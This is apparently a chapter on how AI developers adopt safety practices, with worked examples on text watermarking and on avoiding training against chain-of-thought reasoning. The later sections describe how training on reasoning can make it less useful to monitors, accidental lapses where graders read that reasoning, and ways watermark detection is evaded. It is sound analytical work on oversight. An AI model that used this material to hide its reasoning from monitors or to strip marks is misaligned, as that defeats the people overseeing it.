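In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and repeated the point to the American radio network NPR (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

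Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch article, quotes Robinson's central argument. He wrote that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices.

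The two accounts are compatible, which an evaluator who simply decided whom to believe would miss. As these outlets report it, OpenAI's reply is about whether safeguards are improving, while Robinson's complaint is about whether they are improving fast enough. A company can add safeguards every month and still launch products too quickly for its staff to check them properly.

Robinson was well placed to know how much time his team had before each launch. He may have known less about safeguards that other teams built, and someone who has just resigned over a company's culture has a reason to remember its worst moments. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring customers and regulators. Neither account gives an evaluator the named safety result, the decision about it and the decision-maker's reasoning that a configuration needs.

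An evaluator could test the competing claims by comparing Robinson's 12 launches, all at one developer. The evaluator could ask him which launches left enough time for safety work and how they differed from the rest, then check his answer with managers who stayed. Dated drafts of the safety reports could show how long each team had and whether any finding delayed a release. Robinson's criticism would need qualifying if launches slowed down whenever testers found a serious problem. If testers kept finding serious problems and the launch dates never moved, OpenAI's general assurance would carry little weight.

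Current staff may be reluctant to help. Bot Mutiny refers to reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch did not connect the dismissals with Robinson's resignation, but employees who heard about them could well be more cautious about talking to outsiders.

### What outside auditors may add

Auditors might see internal records that outsiders cannot. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls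 are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance by then.

The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published list also contains no terms of access, such as whether an auditor may read internal messages, interview staff without a manager in the room, or test a model before its release.

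It matters just as much who will read the findings. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that boards of directors would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). That would inform the directors, but people outside the company might not learn what the auditors found.

The audits may also check something other than what the evaluator wants to know. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) describes an accord under which companies put their own controls in place and then submit them to internal and external review. An auditor could confirm that a developer follows all its controls without asking why the monitoring method is not among them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord by asking who audits the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the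 answer because she runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment.

Until a company publishes its auditor's terms, hiring an auditor counts only as "adopted on paper" on the uptake scale. The evaluator can ask each company who chose the auditor, which records the auditor may see and whether the auditor may publish anything. The deadline also allows a before-and-after comparison. If the six companies write more candidly about failed safeguards in their system cards in 2027, and developers outside the accord do not, the audits are a plausible reason. However, the six chose to sign, so some may already have planned to disclose more.

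## Worked example: text watermarking at Google and OpenAI

Unlike the imaginary monitoring method in the earlier examples, text watermarking is a real technique, so outsiders can check when developers began using it. Google and OpenAI both built working methods for watermarking their chatbots' text. Google added its version to the Gemini chatbot in 2024. OpenAI left its own unreleased and did not begin marking text in its products until October 2026, when it did so by default only in the European Union.

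### How the mark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which one it picks. After "The weather today was cold and", for instance, "grey" and "overcast" would do equally well. A watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding tokens. The text looks ordinary to readers, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match it more often than they would by chance. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI.

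*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's version, SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. A secret function, which depends on the key and the previous four tokens, scores each candidate 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. Winners meet in the next round under a new function until one token is left. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. To detect the mark, they average the scores of all the tokens in a passage. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text scores higher.

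How much higher depends on how much choice the model had. Let *c* be the probability that the two candidates in a first-round match are the same token. If they are the same, the winner scores 1 half the time. If they differ, at least one of them has a 1 three-quarters of the time. The winner's average score is therefore

1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4

When only one token is right, as in a sum, a book title or most computer code, *c* is close to 1 and the watermark is almost undetectable. It works best in long passages of open-ended prose. With two candidates per match, the method leaves each token's chance of selection unchanged on average, so the watermark need not make the text worse.

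### Who marked text, and when

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May 2024 that it was extending its SynthID watermarks to text, and warned that the technique "isn't a silver bullet". The watermark covers text from the Gemini app and website.

Before adopting the watermark, Dathathri and colleagues tested it on live traffic. They sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' ratings across nearly 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02 per cent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on any of five measures of quality. Watermarking increased the time a small model took to generate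 each token by 0.57 per cent.

The live test is good evidence that people do not find watermarked text worse, but it did not measure whether they would mind that someone could later identify the text as Gemini's.

In August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a text watermark and a detector for it but had released neither. According to The Verge's summary of that report, *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the system had been ready for about a year and the company was divided over releasing it. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes survey figures that the *Journal* found in internal documents. In April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In a separate survey that month, OpenAI found that 69 per cent of ChatGPT users expected cheating detection to lead to false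 accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival did not.

That last figure is easy to overstate. These users said they would use ChatGPT less, not that they would stop using it, and what people say in surveys often differs from what they later do.

OpenAI confirmed its research on text watermarking in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had prioritized marking images and audio, which it said were widely considered riskier, and was still studying text.

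Little had changed by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute looked for text watermarks at seven developers and found one in use only at Google. It listed OpenAI's watermark as unreleased research and found none at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI. In 2026, the blogger mvidmar still described Google as the only operator with a text watermark in production.

The table places three of these companies on the uptake scale. It covers text watermarking in general because the companies do not all use the same method.

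| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | In use | Tested | No public evidence |
| July 2025 | Still in use a year later | Tested | No public evidence |
| August 2026 | Still in use | Adopted on paper | In use for new models, worldwide |
| October 2026 | Still in use | In use for API customers who choose it; default for the EU on its way | In use for new models, worldwide |

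In 2024, OpenAI's staff had built and tested text watermarking, but the company had postponed a decision on whether to release it. An evaluator can therefore assume that OpenAI understood the idea and ask what the people who could release it expected to happen.

### What Article 50(2) changed

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The duty applied to newly launched systems from 2 August 2026, while providers of systems already on the European market had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

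The Act does not name a technique. A European Commission study (2026) set out criteria for judging one: whether it separates AI text from human text, survives editing, performs consistently, resists forgery, lets people check the result, and could work across providers. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) reported that the code's first draft committed signatories to several layers of marking. Anthropic counted about 190 signatories by the summer.

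Anthropic and OpenAI both responded, citing the Act as their reason. Anthropic signed the code in July and adopted a version of SynthID-Text for models launched from August. InfoQ (2026) reports that the mark works the same way on Claude's website, in its programming tools and through partner cloud services. Anthropic says the mark applies worldwide because the company does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

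OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company presents the watermark as a response to the Act and says the technology is early and has significant limitations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, would get marked text in the EU over the following weeks. Companies that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) could turn on the watermark for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations may apply to use the detector.

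So OpenAI does watermark text now, but outside the EU only for API customers who ask for it.

### Three configurations

Of the candidate configurations for a safety result, three fit this history well enough to be worth testing. The first is a version of the "exit door":

*If many of a chatbot's users would rather nobody could tell they had used it, and they can switch to a rival that leaves no mark, managers will expect to lose them, and the watermark will stop at "tested".*

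The second, a "price tag" configuration, is meant to explain Google:

*If a developer can try a watermark on live traffic and finds that users like the marked text just as much and that it costs almost nothing to run, product managers will see no reason to object, and the developer will put it into its main chatbot.*

There is some evidence for the reasoning here. Pushmeet Kohli, a Google DeepMind vice-president who worked on SynthID-Text, told Axios that a sophisticated method is no use if a company cannot run it at the scale at which people use AI (*Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024).

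The third is the "legal file":

*If a regulator can fine a developer for unmarked text, its lawyers will treat unmarked text as a liability, and the developer will mark text by the deadline and only where the law applies.*

### Two developers in 2024

Comparing Google with OpenAI in 2024 raises problems for all three explanations. Neither company yet had a legal duty to mark text, so the legal explanation cannot account for Google's decision to go ahead. Legislators had already agreed on the EU AI Act, and Google may have been preparing for it, but OpenAI also sold in Europe and faced the same prospect.

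The effect of watermarking on text quality explains the difference little better. Google's test showed that the watermark did little harm to quality, and OpenAI's public objections in 2024 were about evasion and unfairness. If neither company thought watermarking would noticeably damage its text, then concern about quality cannot explain why only Google adopted it. Google would probably have stopped if its test had shown serious damage, but the lack of damage was not enough to make OpenAI act.

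The exit-door explanation fits OpenAI but seems to predict that Google would hold back too, since a Gemini user could move to ChatGPT as easily as the reverse. To keep the explanation, the evaluator has to find another condition that differed between the companies. Google may have risked less, because it earned most of its money from advertising while OpenAI depended heavily on ChatGPT. Or Gemini's users may have had less reason to fear the watermark. Both suggestions are plausible, but they were made after the event, and an explanation that gains a new condition whenever a case contradicts it can fit any outcome.

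### Two media at OpenAI

The contrast between images and text inside OpenAI is more useful. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company began putting Google's SynthID into images made with ChatGPT, Codex and its API in May 2026. It had been attaching signed records of origin to its images since 2024. On 31 July 2026 it added SynthID to audio. It also opened a public tool for checking images.

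This rules out the explanations that OpenAI was indifferent to showing where AI content comes from or that it objected to outside work in general, since it took its image watermark from a direct competitor. For text, OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain. Rijo reports that OpenAI found textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text. OpenAI published no figures for that comparison, so a preference for its own work may have influenced the choice of method. That preference cannot explain the long delay, because OpenAI had its own text watermark all along.

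The remaining possible explanations depend on how text differs from images. Someone who hands in a ChatGPT essay has more to lose from detection than most people who make a picture, as must be true if watermarking text drives users away. But text is also easier to alter, and many more people use AI to improve their own writing than to touch up their own drawings, so the comparison doesn't rule out any of the three explanations. The EU's rules also complicate the comparison, since OpenAI marked images and audio shortly before the August deadline and may have done so partly to prepare for it.

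### One developer at two dates

OpenAI was withholding a text watermark in August 2024 and released one in October 2026. The Act's duty took effect between those dates, and OpenAI acted about two months before the December deadline for older systems. But Anthropic had also announced its mark in August, and OpenAI may have improved its technique.

The geography of the rollout separates these explanations better than its dates do. A better method, or a new view of the value of marking text, would apply as much in Brazil or Canada as in France. OpenAI made the mark a default only where the Act applies, which closely matches what the legal explanation predicts. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", which is a reason to start somewhere small but not, by itself, a reason to start with the EU.

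Anthropic looks like a counterexample because it applies its mark well beyond the places the law covers. Its stated reason is a technical limitation, so an evaluator can check what it does if it finds a way to restrict the mark by region. If it then uses that restriction, the legal explanation holds for Anthropic too. If it keeps marking everywhere, something besides the law is at work.

Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, identifies another way Anthropic may exceed its duty. Claude's watermark can appear in text that the model has only proofread, which the Act exempts. In practice the excess may be small. Anthropic points out that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so a proofread letter has few places for it, perhaps too few for a detector to find it.

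### Four rival explanations

OpenAI's own explanation in 2024 was partly that the mark was easy to remove. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that the detector worked well against light paraphrasing but not against translation, rewriting by another model, or having the model insert a special character between words and then deleting it. OpenAI called evasion "trivial". The new detector still had this weakness in 2026. Rijo reports that it catches about 80 per cent of marked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95 per cent at twice that length, but only 17 per cent after someone has changed a quarter of the words.

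The ease of removing a watermark therefore cannot have been an absolute obstacle, since Google accepted the same weakness from the start and OpenAI released its mark without having solved it. But it may well have affected the decision in combination with how easily users could switch to another chatbot. A mark that a determined cheat can remove in a minute offers little benefit to offset the customers it might drive away. Willison makes a version of this argument, writing that with several good chatbots available, a cheat can use one without a watermark, so the developer that adds one achieves little and puts itself at a disadvantage.

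The second rival explanation is unfairness, which covers two worries, the first being false accusation. Detectors that guess from style may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, as Dathathri and colleagues note. A watermark detector does not judge style, so it should avoid that bias, but it still makes mistakes. OpenAI reports its detection rates at a target of 1 per cent false alarms. If a university ran the detector on 10,000 answers of about 150 words, 100 of them straight from ChatGPT, the detector would catch about 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the accusations would be false. If 1,000 of the answers came from ChatGPT, it would catch about 800 and wrongly flag about 90. The survey respondents who expected false accusations therefore had reason to, particularly where cheating is rare.

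The other worry applies even when detection is accurate. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* quotes OpenAI's concern that watermarking could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. If someone drafted an email in Polish and had ChatGPT translate it, every sentence of the translation would carry the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar problem for press officers who write their own releases and use Claude to clean up or translate them. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word.

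These are serious objections, and OpenAI may have meant them. In 2026 it responded to them by restricting the detector, and Rijo reports that it cited the risk of missed marks and false alarms. The same safeguard was available in 2024. If unfairness had been the main concern, OpenAI could have marked text and kept the detector to itself, as Google largely did. The likely reply is that a mark nobody can check has little value, but then unfairness again seems insufficient to explain the decision on its own.

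That makes control of the detector important in its own right. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute described access to Google's detector as limited, and Anthropic's help pages now describe its own as a private preview for eligible organisations. A student whose teacher cannot run the detector has little reason to switch chatbots, so a developer that restricts access to the detector can expect to lose fewer users. Restricted access is the best candidate for the condition missing from the exit-door explanation when it was applied to Google. It also explains how OpenAI could release a mark in 2026 with limited risk to its business, but not why OpenAI did not do so earlier. People at OpenAI may have thought of the mark and a widely available detector as one product, since the surveys, as the *Journal* reported them, asked about a "detection tool" and "cheating detection technology".

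Ball objects that when detectors are restricted, a provider can comply fully with Article 50(2) while a person who receives AI content learns nothing from the mark.

Finally, the companies' business models differ, and this is the hardest rival explanation to test. Google has other sources of income and, as the owner of a search engine, may have its own uses for recognising machine-written pages. Nothing in the public record shows that either consideration influenced the decision. Anthropic, which sells largely to businesses, will provide indirect evidence. It now marks text everywhere, while OpenAI mostly does not outside the EU, which is close to the situation OpenAI's survey asked people to imagine. The headline of TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* quoted a prediction that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers". If Claude usage outside the EU holds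 steady, OpenAI's 30 per cent figure will look exaggerated, at least for business customers. Anthropic's figures would be of little use for judging how students would respond.

### Which explanation survives

OpenAI began marking text in 2026 because of the EU AI Act. An evaluator can be confident of this because the company gives that reason, the timing fits, and OpenAI marks text by default only where the Act applies. The company also had little to gain by inventing this reason, since complying with a law is less flattering than choosing to do what is right.

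It is less certain why OpenAI held back before then. The best-supported explanation is that it feared losing users to rivals that did not watermark, provided the evaluator adds that OpenAI expected outsiders to be able to use the detector. The company surveyed users about this possibility, and the question assumed that a rival would not watermark, which was true of every major chatbot except Gemini. The survey shows that OpenAI considered the risk, but not that the risk decided the matter, and the *Journal*'s sources chose which documents to share. Evasion and stigma probably contributed, and confidence here should be moderate at most.

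Google's early adoption remains the least explained part of the pattern. The watermark took little compute, which made adoption possible, and restricting access to the detector probably made it safe for the business. But with so few companies to compare, an evaluator cannot separate these conditions from other things particular to Google.

The law may also have influenced OpenAI in two ways. It exposed the company to fines, and it forced competitors in Europe to mark their text too, which made it harder for users there to switch to an unmarked alternative. Both conditions hold in the EU, so the launch there can't be used to separate their effects. OpenAI's later decisions elsewhere could be, because each explanation predicts a different trigger for extending the default.

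| Why OpenAI does not mark text by default outside the EU | When it should extend the default |
|---|---|
| Users could switch to unmarked chatbots | When its main competitors mark text there too, whatever the law |
| Detection makes too many mistakes | When the detector copes better with short or edited passages |
| No law requires it | When another large market passes a similar rule |

An evaluator who cannot wait should look for the paper that OpenAI's managers considered when they chose a regional default in 2026. A forecast of users lost in the United States would support the explanation that OpenAI feared losing users, while a paper that discussed only error rates and wrongly accused students would count against it. For the earlier period, the evaluator should look for any record of the 2023 or 2024 decision not to release the watermark, and interview the executive who made it. After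 hearing the executive's account, the evaluator could ask whether OpenAI would have marked its text in 2024 if every competitor had done so. A yes would identify competition as the obstacle. If the answer is no, the evaluator should ask what else would have had to change, and why the company did not consider marking the text while keeping the detector private.

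## Worked example: the advice not to train against a model's written reasoning

Outsiders can't test whether developers follow this advice, as anyone with the right detector can test for a watermark, because it concerns something developers should avoid doing while they train a model. Researchers at several competing companies have endorsed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted it and later found that they had broken it by accident.

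Many recent models, known as reasoning models, write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other AI models to check these steps for signs of trouble. Researchers have found that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour. The resulting advice is to judge a model in training by its answers and actions, not by its written reasoning.

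### How the advice spread

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. In each episode, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another AI model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Whether training follows the advice depends mostly on what the grader can read. The way the reasoning is written can raise or lower the score if the grader sees it, but not if the grader sees only the answer.

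Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the result in March 2025. In July, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) gave it a much wider platform in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint statement by 11 authors from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, one each from Meta and Amazon, and researchers from universities, non-profits and the British government's AI Security Institute. They asked developers to measure how well overseers can judge a model from its reasoning (its "monitorability"), publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

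They did not ask for a ban. Training that rewards good reasoning steps might make models safer, and a developer might reasonably accept slightly less informative reasoning in exchange for a much better-behaved model. They also wrote as individuals, so signing did not commit their employers.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) proposed the advice as an industry norm: "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", where CoT stands for chain of thought. The Forum also declined to recommend that developers publish their models' reasoning, because publication would give them a reason to tidy it up. Like the joint statement, the brief allows other goals to override the norm.

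The qualifier "all else equal" makes the advice easy to agree with and hard to break knowingly, because a developer that lets graders judge the reasoning can always reply that other things were not equal. An evaluator therefore has to check whether each developer kept to the rule it set itself.

Not all training aimed at a model's reasoning does damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output, without using a monitor's verdict as the reward. The method improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less useful to overseers through earlier training. The paper dates from October 2026, so it cannot explain what developers did before then. But an evaluator who counted every reward based on reasoning as a breach of the advice would group this method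 with the practice whose damage it is meant to repair.

### What each developer has disclosed

OpenAI's own staff produced the result, which puts the company at least at "tested" on the uptake scale. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) added tests of how monitorability changes as models grow and train for longer. The rule appears in OpenAI's March 2026 post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which mentions an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. In the same post, OpenAI promised to report a related measure in its system cards, starting with the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

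About two months later OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the reasoning during part of that model's training. It had built an automatic detector for this fault and run it on past training runs. Before publishing, it sent a draft to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of misaligned AI. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

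Anthropic was slower to state a rule. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, has a section on how faithfully the model's reasoning reflects its decisions, but Anthropic did not disclose there whether it had trained against the reasoning. It addressed that question for Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks later, in the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, then left the subject out of the card for Claude Opus 4.5.

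Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, is much more explicit. Anthropic states that it does not train against any monitoring of chains of thought, with two exceptions. First, it filtered some training examples, taken from earlier models' transcripts, with tools that could read the reasoning. Second, a technical error let the code that calculates rewards see the reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

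This was at least the second such accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an earlier error in Opus 4.6, which exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of episodes, mostly near the end of training. It also says that graders could see Claude Opus 4's reasoning because, as far as Redwood could tell, Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

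Google DeepMind had more authors on the joint statement than any other organisation, yet in autumn 2025 neither Google DeepMind nor xAI had disclosed whether it trained against its models' reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They credit Google DeepMind with reporting how legible the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model is and how often monitors that read it catch bad behaviour. Those figures help to show whether the reasoning is useful, but not what the graders read.

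Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been more open about departing from the advice than other developers have been about following it. The Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 describes a harmlessness grader that saw the reasoning as well as the answer, and a reward for reasoning in a consistent language. DeepSeek published two months before Baker and colleagues did, so it cannot have been rejecting their advice. MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a grader. It released M1 in June 2025, three months after Baker and colleagues' paper and a month before the joint statement. Alibaba's account of Qwen3 and Zhipu AI's account of GLM-4.5 do not make clear what their graders could read.

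| Developer | Step reached by late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In use, with disclosed lapses | Public commitment, and a scan of its own past training runs |
| Anthropic | In use, with disclosed lapses | Rule and exceptions stated in its April 2026 risk update |
| Google DeepMind | Tested | Measurements of its models' reasoning, but no public evidence of a rule about training |
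| xAI | No public evidence | None of the joint statement's authors gave xAI as an affiliation |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax | Known contrary practice in 2025 models | Their own technical papers |

The fifth step, "still in use a year later", is harder to confirm. OpenAI assured METR in August 2025 that GPT-5 had faced no direct training pressure of the kind the advice warns against, so its stated practice is more than a year old. But a grader was reading some of the reasoning during that year, and OpenAI learned this only when it scanned for it. An evaluator relying only on OpenAI's statements would have recorded unbroken use.

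### Agreeing and carrying out

Vogel and Punton warned that officials might adopt procedures for using evidence only on paper. The case of OpenAI and Anthropic is odder, since people there wanted to follow the rule, wrote it down and still broke it. Researchers and executives can adopt the rule in a meeting, but keeping it depends on every engineer who builds a training task and connects it to a grader. One configuration cannot explain both adopting the rule and keeping it, because the people and their reasoning differ.

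For agreement, the configuration might be:

*If a developer's safety staff already read models' reasoning to find faults, they will expect graders that judge the reasoning to spoil a tool they rely on, and the developer will publish a rule against it.*

OpenAI fits well because its researchers argue that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs, so they had a useful monitoring method to lose. The rule also seems easy to follow, because a developer only has to withhold information from a grader, not buy computing power or accept a weaker product. That explains why the "price tag", a serious obstacle for many safety results, is barely visible here.

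Anthropic fits less well. It published a rule while warning that reading a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to tell whether the model is attempting something harmful. Its staff may have valued the rule because, as the company says in the same document, supervising the reasoning could also distort alignment evaluations, the tests Anthropic uses to judge how a model will behave.

Google DeepMind does not fit the configuration, which predicts a published rule because the company's staff helped to write the joint statement and they measure monitorability. Either the company keeps its rule private, which would be consistent with its limits on publishing research, or its researchers agree with the advice but the company has not adopted it. An interview with one of the 11 authors could probably show which is true.

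The execution configuration concerns what happens after a company has a rule:

*If many teams build training tasks separately and nobody has the job of checking what every grader can read, each team will assume that its own set-up follows the rule, and some graders will read the reasoning for months before anyone notices.*

In the contrasting case, a developer checks every task automatically before training and makes someone responsible for acting on the results. Engineers there learn about mistakes while they are still easy to fix, so exposure should be rare and brief.

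Most of this configuration comes from Redwood Research, which describes its account of events inside Anthropic as wild speculation. The outcome is well documented, since Anthropic has confirmed the error and where it occurred. The reasoning behind it is a guess, because Anthropic has not published an account of whether a check existed or who was responsible for it.

### Engineering complexity or weak checks

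A developer might break the rule simply because modern training is complicated. A frontier model trains on a large mixture of tasks, and one mistake in setting up any of them can pass the model's reasoning to a grader. The lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic fit this explanation. Anthropic's error affected only three kinds of task, which also fits, though a fault in one shared component could have produced the same pattern.

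Complexity explains why mistakes happen better than it explains why they last. Anthropic found a small exposure in Opus 4.6 and reported it in that model's system card. The much larger error was affecting the same model at the time and went on to affect Mythos Preview. A thorough search after the first discovery should have found the larger error, and the failure to find it is the best public evidence that the checks were weak.

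How easy the errors were to find depends on how common they were. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of episodes and an engineer inspects *n* episodes at random, looking at exactly what the grader received, the chance of finding at least one affected episode is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Lapse | Share of episodes | Chance of finding it in 100 | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's larger error | 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
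| OpenAI's | 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| Anthropic's smaller error | At most 0.01% | At most 1% | About 30,000 |

Redwood Research suggests checking 100 samples, which it thinks would probably have caught the larger error if the person checking knew that graders were not supposed to see the reasoning. It estimates that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and building a fairly reliable check a couple of weeks. Those are an outsider's estimates, and Redwood accepts that a sample drawn before the first model trains may not represent the tasks it will see later. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be tiny beside the cost of training a frontier model, so money is an unlikely explanation.

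Inspection by hand had almost no chance of finding the smaller error. The practical check for it is a program that alters only the reasoning in a recorded episode and tests whether the score changes. "Weak checks" therefore covers two different failings. Missing the larger error suggests that nobody looked, while any company without automated tools would normally have missed the smaller one.

OpenAI's experience supports the same explanation. The company found its own lapse only when it built a scanner. Shortly before it disclosed the lapse, Redwood Research had praised it for apparently succeeding where Anthropic had failed. An evaluator working at that moment would have tried to explain a difference between the two companies, perhaps by OpenAI's greater reliance on reading the reasoning, when most of the difference was in what each had discovered and disclosed. It would be the same mistake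 to treat the absence of reported lapses at Google DeepMind or xAI as a good record.

### Competing goals for how the reasoning reads

Developers may also want the reasoning to be short, polite, in one language or free of offensive content. Korbak and colleagues note that such goals are an active area of research, and each gives developers a reason to let a grader see the reasoning.

This explains the open-weight developers better than weak checks do. DeepSeek and MiniMax described their graders in published papers as part of the method, so they weren't using them by mistake. Users who download a model can read all of its reasoning, which makes readability part of the product. A version of the agreement configuration for these companies is that where customers read the reasoning, product staff will treat it as text to improve and graders will judge it. Nothing public shows that anyone at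 either company reasoned this way, and DeepSeek had no published warning to weigh against readability when it trained R1.

Competing goals are a plausible explanation for some of Anthropic's lapses but not others. Anthropic says it trained Mythos Preview partly on data from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and that the first models in that line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. With Opus 4, too, the company does not seem to have decided what it wanted. An evaluator should count that as a failure to agree on a rule, not a failure to carry one out.

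The 8 per cent error is different because it occurred in spreadsheet tasks and engineering problems. Someone at Anthropic who wanted presentable reasoning would probably have started by rewarding it in ordinary conversation or in requests on sensitive subjects. The location therefore supports Anthropic's description of a technical error, although that description is also the one that suits the company best.

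A subtler version of the explanation is that Anthropic gave the rule lower priority than other work. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when arguing that its models were safe, and does not regard the lapses as typical of the company's level of care. Priority also explained much of what happened in the FIRE care homes, and the explanation risks being circular here too, because a lapse is easily taken as proof of low priority. An evaluator can check Anthropic's reliance on reasoning separately by counting the safety claims in its risk reports that depend on it. If the explanation is right, a company that starts to base more safety claims on reasoning should also start to check its graders more carefully.

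### Silence

Developers most commonly respond to the advice by saying nothing, which leaves open whether they follow it. When Anthropic omitted the subject from the Sonnet 4.5 card, some outside researchers took this as mild evidence that the company was training against the model's written reasoning, because the rest of the card was so detailed. They also acknowledged that not mentioning a training method is the default.

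Developers have commercial reasons for that default, since describing their graders gives competitors information about their training. As one remedy, critics suggest disclosing the details to an independent body such as METR, which could publish its conclusions without them. General assurances are less useful, because a company that avoids "direct" pressure on the reasoning may still apply a good deal of indirect pressure, and outsiders can't tell from the assurance how much.

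Europe may soon provide better records. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, explains that the EU's code of practice turns the joint statement's request for monitorability reports into a filing to the AI Office. If the Office released these filings, an evaluator could compare them with system cards. The evaluator could also ask officials whether a company that is silent in public has reported anything to them.

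### Did the lapses do damage?

Anthropic does not know how much its error affected Mythos Preview, though it considers some effect on the model's reasoning plausible. It judged that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring and security posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but conceded that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Redwood Research thanked Anthropic for its openness and focused on the concern about future models. It argued that a developer that cannot follow a simple rule about its graders will struggle to convince anyone that its safety evaluations were carried out as planned, especially as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

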